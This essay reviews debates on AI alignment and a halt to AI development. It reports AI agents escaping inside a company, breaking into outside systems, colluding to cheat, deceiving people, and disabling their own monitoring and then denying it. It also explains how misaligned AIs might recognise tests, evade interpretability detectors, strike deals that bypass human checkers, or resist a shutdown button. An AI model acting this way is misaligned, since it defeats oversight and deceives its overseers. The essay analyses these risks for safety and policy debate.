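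Some invented numbers illustrate how both can be right. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned AI passes a test 99% of the time. If a misaligned AI passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the AI is aligned from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.20), or about 83%. If a misaligned AI has worked out what the testers want and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95), or about 51%.

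Repeating the test doesn't help much. Even ten independent passes would bring the second figure only to about 60%, and the passes wouldn't be independent, because an AI that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next. Yudkowsky argues that misaligned models pass more often as they become more capable, so the same test is less informative about each new model.

A *failed* test, by contrast, raises the chance of misalignment to about 99% in the first case and 83% in the second, so it's strong evidence in both. This supports Marcus's proposal to stop when a model fails rather than relax when it passes.

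### GPT-9 against GPT-10

Aaronson had another reason to doubt that the outcome would depend on one AI. If GPT-10 were the first unaligned superintelligence, GPT-9 would already be in wide use, and people could use it to help stop GPT-10. Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would work with humans instead of with GPT-10. Aaronson said it might not, but he wasn't certain of that.

Yudkowsky's question deserves a better answer than it got. Part of that answer is his own exception, that an aligned GPT-9 has a reason to help. An unaligned GPT-9 may have as much to fear from GPT-10 as we do, since its goals needn't match GPT-10's any more than ours. Yudkowsky's argument here works only if the two AIs can strike a deal that leaves people out.

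Yudkowsky argues in his essay that AIs with different goals could collude. Suppose people ask one AI, which secretly wants paperclips, to check a machine designed by another, which secretly wants staples. The designer commits itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has good reason to approve. Humans can't reason about an AI's code in this way, so they can't join the bargain.

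Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI could ever take over alone, but he notes that they would probably need other AIs' help, for example to fend off a superintelligent hacker. The more people depend on AIs to restrain other AIs, the more power the AIs hold collectively. He suggests denying them private ways to communicate and relying, where possible, on tools that have no goals of their own or that people can check themselves. He expects this to get difficult with highly superintelligent agents.

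AIs might also defeat humanity without making a deal with each other, by separately seizing power at around the same time. If two AIs escape in different countries six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second escapes, but escapes a few days apart would be much worse. Aaronson's hope is reasonable, but it means the first critical try involves a population of AIs instead of a single one, and people still have to get that try right.

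### Looking inside, and the switch

Some researchers would rather make failure survivable than get everything right in advance. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that even if nobody can solve alignment, developers can learn to catch a misaligned model and fix it, much as bumpers keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. To do this with an AI that hides its misalignment by behaving well, they have to see what it's thinking.

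At the roundtable, Aaronson described a lie detector from Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley. Researchers train a language model to lie, using many examples such as "two plus two is five". They then find an internal layer of the network that still represents the truth, or at least what the training data treated as true, before the output layer overrides it. A detector that reads this earlier layer can catch lies that can't be detected from the model's answers alone. In the example above, this would bring the misaligned pass rate back down, because saying the right thing would no longer be enough to pass.

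Yudkowsky predicted that a good enough detector would go off, unless the AI was smart enough to route its thoughts around the detector. "Now what?" he asked. Aaronson said that people would then have a warning bell that everyone could understand. Yudkowsky doubted that they would act on it. His essay also gives a technical reason for doubt: catching a medium-strength AI planning to kill people doesn't teach anyone to build a stronger one that isn't.

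A detector for bad thoughts becomes less reliable if developers train the model not to set it off. Training then rewards the model for no longer having the bad thoughts, but also for having them in a form the detector misses. Developers can instead use the detector only as a final check after training. But if they retrain after every alarm and release the first model that passes, they are still selecting for models that evade the detector, though more slowly.

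Christiano thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the state of the field. Four years later, lc judged that researchers understood "a little bit more" of what goes on inside neural networks, and expected faster progress because AI companies were training models to help. The need for interpretability is also growing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are getting harder to oversee and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading the models' written reasoning.

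Another way to keep retries is to solve the switch problem, so that people could still change an AI's goal with a button. The reward for being switched can't be too small or too large, and even the exact amount fails. Suppose, for example, that an agent expects 10 units of value from its present goal and would lose all 10 if a button press gave it a new one.

- If the designers pay it nothing for being switched, it will spend up to 10 units to stop anyone pressing the button.
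- If they pay it 12, it gains 2 from a press, so it will try to get people to press.
- If they pay it exactly 10, it doesn't care either way. But then it doesn't care whether the button *works*. If repairing a broken wire costs a tenth of a unit, it won't bother, and if a copy of itself is slightly cheaper to build without the button, it will leave the button out.

The right compensation also changes whenever the agent learns something that alters what it expects to achieve. MIRI looked for a formula that avoided these difficulties and failed. Christiano doesn't see this as much evidence that the problem is unworkable, because he thinks MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. lc observes that when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, today's AI agents follow the new ones. That's encouraging, but agents with little stake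 in their current task are weak evidence of how an agent with a real stake would behave.

### The incidents of 2026

Aaronson said in 2023 that people might get several retries, with AIs that tried to take over but were "really inept at it". Yudkowsky didn't rule this out. He said the lesson of such an attempt would be to shut the whole thing down.

Nothing in 2026 was clearly an attempt to take over, but AIs misbehaved early and visibly. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, agents at OpenAI began breaking loose inside the company in May, soon reached the internet, and by July were breaking into other companies' systems. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and in August it emerged that things had been much worse. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien also describe large groups of agents cooperating to cheat on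 tasks and acquire resources, which is a problem for plans that rely on AIs to keep each other in check.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

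In a grim way, this is what Hughes and Aaronson would have hoped for. The models blundered before they could win, people found out, and developers made changes. In October, for example, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should surprise anyone who expected the first misaligned AIs to be hiding already.

Other recorded cases did involve deception, though. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, which isn't among Anthropic's four cases, a Claude model deceived real people outside the test. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty". *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

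The UK institute later reran its scenario with newer Claude models. They attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, or the newer models may have been better at recognising tests. Lower attack rates alone can't show which explanation is right, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky had raised with Marcus's proposal.

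METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is the most directly relevant to how close the first critical try is. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

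Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where people start relying on what AIs choose to do, rather than on what they can't do. If METR is right, that point hadn't come by July 2026, and the risk was low mainly because of limits on what AIs could do, which Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove.

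## The call for an international halt

At the roundtable, Yudkowsky called for a treaty to limit AI training. He said governments should track the chips capable of training AI and allow them only in licensed, monitored data centres. Nobody would be allowed to train an AI more powerful than GPT-4. That ceiling might have to fall over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

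He said that to enforce the halt, if North Korea stole a shipment of these chips and built a data centre, other countries would have to be ready to destroy it "by conventional means", meaning without nuclear weapons. He thought they had to be willing in advance because countries might otherwise refuse to sign, asking why they should give someone else the advantage.

Yudkowsky argued that the halt had to be worldwide because he expected a single superintelligence to wreck every country, not only the one that built it. In Aaronson's transcript he says, "Any superintelligence anywhere is everyone's last problem". A country that closes its dirtiest factories gets cleaner air even if its neighbours don't close theirs, but a country that stopped work on superintelligence would still be wrecked if another country built it.

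Aaronson asked whether Yudkowsky would have researchers stop trying to make progress. Yudkowsky wanted them to keep working on systems at GPT-4's level but go no further, because nobody knew how fast capabilities would rise beyond it. He guessed that GPT-5 wouldn't end the world, but said he didn't know. He also suggested "some human intelligence augmentation with AlphaFold 4 before we try building GPT-8". AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, stood here for AI that does little besides biology. In his view, methods that work on weak AIs may fail on strong ones, so decades of studying GPT-4 might still not be enough, which is presumably why he wanted smarter people as well as more time.

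### The TIME essay

Yudkowsky had made the same demand in TIME magazine in March 2023, in reply to an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current capabilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could "very reasonably take at least half that long". He might exempt AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, and not to the point of talking or planning, but he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

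Yudkowsky was blunter about force in the essay than at the roundtable. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that would reduce the risk of large training runs. He didn't repeat the point about nuclear risk at the roundtable, but his example of North Korea raises it, because that country has nuclear weapons.

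Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether this was ordinary treaty enforcement. One objected that the strikes would also hit countries that had never signed. Another replied that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and flouted it might face military force too. A third cited two Israeli air strikes, on an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007, neither of which led to war. But someone pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The precedents are therefore weakest for the cases that matter most, China and North Korea.

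### The danger of the cure

Aaronson said he was "not ready to go there". He could imagine a threat so imminent that governments would have to intervene, but he worried about "causing a catastrophe in the process of trying to prevent one". The conversation moved on before Yudkowsky could reply.

Whether to bomb an illegal data centre depends on the risk of war and on how much the strike would lower the chance of extinction, not only on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss is 2.5% of everyone alive, so the strike saves lives on average only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Even someone who puts the total danger from AI at 50% may doubt that a single illegal data centre accounts for that much of it. A cautious treaty also sets its limit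 well below any level known to be dangerous, so most violations would be nearly harmless in themselves. The main reason to bomb such a data centre would be to stop other countries from following its example. Yudkowsky hoped that being ready to strike would make strikes unnecessary, but deterrence sometimes fails, and Aaronson worried about what would happen then.

Aaronson preferred the ordinary scientific method of breaking a hopeless problem into smaller ones until he found one he could solve, though he admitted there might not be enough time for it to work in this case. Yudkowsky answered that researchers would make progress even in a doomed world, for instance on transparency or on Aaronson's own project, watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in AI text so that people can identify it. He said the question was whether they could make enough progress fast enough. Aaronson joked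 that they just needed to delay the apocalypse by at least one year per year of research. Yudkowsky asked what that delay would look like if it wasn't a moratorium. Aaronson said he didn't know and added, "That's why it's research."

Yudkowsky made the stronger argument in this exchange, since both sides expect some progress and pointing to it doesn't show which side is right. But he told Aaronson that his research programme would take 100 years, and Marcus was right to reply that nobody knows that. Without such a figure, a halt is a precaution in case alignment is slow, and people can reasonably disagree about how much to give up for it.

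Marcus also thought it was far too early to bomb data centres, but he wanted people to start drafting treaties immediately. He had expected Microsoft to withdraw its chatbot Sydney for a while after it did some very strange things, but Microsoft hadn't. He said that by the time the danger was plain, too many people might be pursuing commercial interests, with too little infrastructure in place, for anyone to act. He had proposed an international agency for AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea when the two testified together to the US Senate. Marcus called this "an important baby step" but didn't think it would satisfy Yudkowsky.

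Such an agency wouldn't satisfy MIRI, which has rejected a far stronger arrangement. In September 2025 MIRI considered a single, tightly controlled international project, with all other frontier development banned, and wrote that the most likely outcome by far was still that everyone dies. Controlling who builds superintelligence doesn't help if nobody knows how to build it safely.

### Losing to China

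Marcus said the biggest argument against the six-month pause had been that China would develop GPT-5 first. He answered that going six months faster also leaves six months less to solve alignment. Neither point persuaded Yudkowsky, because he didn't think anyone would solve alignment in time, with or without the extra six months.

Yudkowsky thinks nobody can win a race to superintelligence, because whoever gets there first dies with everybody else. If he is right, China has as much reason to stop as the United States. But a government that expects alignment to work still has a reason to race. Even a government that agrees with Yudkowsky may doubt that its rival does, and keep going in case the rival is cheating. So a halt would require each government to accept his view of the danger, as well as inspections good enough that neither has to trust the other.

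Yudkowsky and Marcus both expected politics to be an obstacle. Yudkowsky imagined that people would catch their AIs lying and still build more of them, "because otherwise China will get ahead". Marcus said he had worried about exactly this for months.

### After the alarm

Aaronson's best hope was that people would agree to stop once they saw something alarming enough. The Alignment Research Center had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, deceive people or make money. It managed to deceive people but couldn't copy itself or hack into other systems, though Aaronson expected that to change. He wanted developers to run such tests before training and releasing each model, and to decide in advance which abilities would set off a "warning bell", so that everyone could agree when a model was "too dangerous to release".

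Yudkowsky asked whether the planet could respond by shutting down all AI research past that point. Aaronson didn't know, but thought the chances were much better with a clear experiment to point to. Yudkowsky said the evidence was already predictable, since in toy models a robot resisted shutdown if it planned far enough ahead. Aaronson replied that this was obvious to Yudkowsky but not to most people, who would say those were just toy models.

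The alarm Aaronson described would stop a company from releasing a model, while the one Yudkowsky described would stop everyone from training a stronger one. Even if it is never released, a model that fails its tests can do harm inside the company, and its makers can use it to build the next one. Aaronson was right that an event may persuade people whom an argument doesn't, but he had no answer for what they should do once persuaded.

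Some of the warning signs appeared in 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems, which GPT-4 had been unable to do. By then companies were selling models far above the limit Yudkowsky had asked for, and they kept selling them. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Soares had made a similar appeal a week earlier in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026).

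Governments responded with measures short of a halt. At the United Nations in September, world leaders called for pacing and coordination. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed this in *Statement* (2026) but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. On 23 November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier, ten companies and six countries, not including the United States or China, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no deadlines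 or common limits on risk.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of them law. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to Aaronson's alarm and has the same gap. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is closer to what Yudkowsky wants because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would begin in mid-2028, after Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence.

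Aaronson was right that visible incidents would move politicians further than arguments had. Yudkowsky's question still has no good answer, because nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to those incidents. Advance promises might not have been enough. Aaronson wrote in 2025 that AI companies were discarding explicit safety commitments once they got in the way.

### How far Aaronson has moved

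That remark comes from his post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He was still much less confident of doom than they were. He doubted that an AI's goals are as independent of its abilities as their argument requires. When he reached the part where the AI covers the Earth in self-replicating nanotechnology within days, "a large part" of him protested that there must be practical bottlenecks. Yet he thought that a reader who agreed with only a quarter of the book should conclude that governments need a more cautious approach and that citizens should press for one.

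In the comments he recalled asking Yudkowsky's circle in 2008 what they wanted him to do, even if they were right. He still thought that was a fair question at the time, and added that their warnings may have sped up the race by drawing the future founders and backers of AI companies to the subject. By 2025 he considered the requests straightforward, and listed more safety and transparency regulation and more alignment research. These measures fall far short of a halt.

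Aaronson's tone changed in September 2026. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to ask to be woken up when AIs broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved the most famous problems in mathematics. "The wild prophecies have come true", he wrote, and he summed up his current position as a three-line scream. He was scathing about people who keep choosing a new sign to wait for. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong.

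This concedes that Yudkowsky identified the right problem, but it doesn't endorse his remedy. Two months later, after AI had proved yet another famous conjecture, Aaronson (2026) prayed in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that "this terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world his children would be glad to live in, but he didn't call for AI development to stop. In 2023 he said he could imagine a threat imminent enough to justify intervening. His recent posts read as though he thinks that threat may have arrived, but he hasn't drawn that conclusion in them.

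### The treaty on paper

Draft treaties have since expanded on Yudkowsky's few sentences. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book, describes itself as illustrative and says its writers aren't well versed in international law. MIRI's governance team published a fuller version that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It measures a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

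The draft is roughly an updated version of the proposal Yudkowsky described at the roundtable in 2023. Its ban looks much stricter, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the new limit. But he had also said that the ceiling might have to fall, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given ability drop threefold every year. At that rate a twentyfold drop takes about 2.7 years, so a ceiling that started at GPT-4's level when it finished training in 2022 would have reached 10²⁴ in 2025.

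The same trend explains the most contentious part of the draft, a ban on research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run cluster achieves perhaps half that rate per chip, so 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. After four more years of improving algorithms, the same 16 chips could match that result in about 18 days. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

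The United States and China would lead the agreement. By the draft's estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Abecassis, one of the draft's main contributors, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to unspecified "other means", a milder phrase than "airstrike" that still allows for one.

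Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that a single leading company could start a pause by stopping its capabilities research and moving the staff to alignment and products. The company would risk losing some of its lead but might set off the wider halt that Yudkowsky wants. Its pause wouldn't replace that halt, since under Irving's plan the company would resume training if the others carried on.

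Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that a government could abuse its new powers over chips and researchers. They answer that the alternative is more dangerous to freedom, because an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology on Earth. They also say that the political will doesn't yet exist, and propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures. Governments would lift the restrictions once alignment research had a years-long record of success.

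Their plan controls the training of new AIs but lets people go on using the old ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this won't be enough once an AI can automate much of AI research, because people could use it to find the better algorithms that the treaty is meant to prevent. Governments would then have to control what people do with existing models, which is far more intrusive. AI companies have automated a good deal of their research since then, so a treaty signed now would probably need such controls. Controlling use is even harder with models that anyone can download. Two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, had already been trained with four or five times the permitted number of operations when the draft came out.

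### The case for going ahead

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the LessWrong user wolajacy argues that a halt would be a mistake even if it worked, whereas most critics call it impractical or premature. Wolajacy writes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Wolajacy also argues that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", because progress currently depends on enormous investment, and losing momentum would scare investors and make restarting difficult.

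A rough calculation shows how much depends on the word "moderate". About 60 million people die every year, so a 30-year halt would see about 1.8 billion deaths, or about 22% of the people now alive. If an aligned superintelligence could have saved them all, and only the present generation counts, the halt is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 22 percentage points. It easily meets that condition on Yudkowsky's view of the risk, but not on that of Marcus, who thinks extinction unlikely. A much smaller reduction is enough if future generations also count, as long as humanity eventually builds superintelligence.

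Yudkowsky wants that too, eventually, so the dispute is partly about whether a halt would ever end. An AI winter needn't be permanent. If computing keeps getting twice as cheap every two years, as Moore's law suggests, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $30,000 after 30 years, and nobody would need investors to fund it. But cheap computing would also make the ban almost impossible to police. A treaty that lasted that long would probably have to limit progress in chips as well, which would make wolajacy's fear of a lost future much more plausible.
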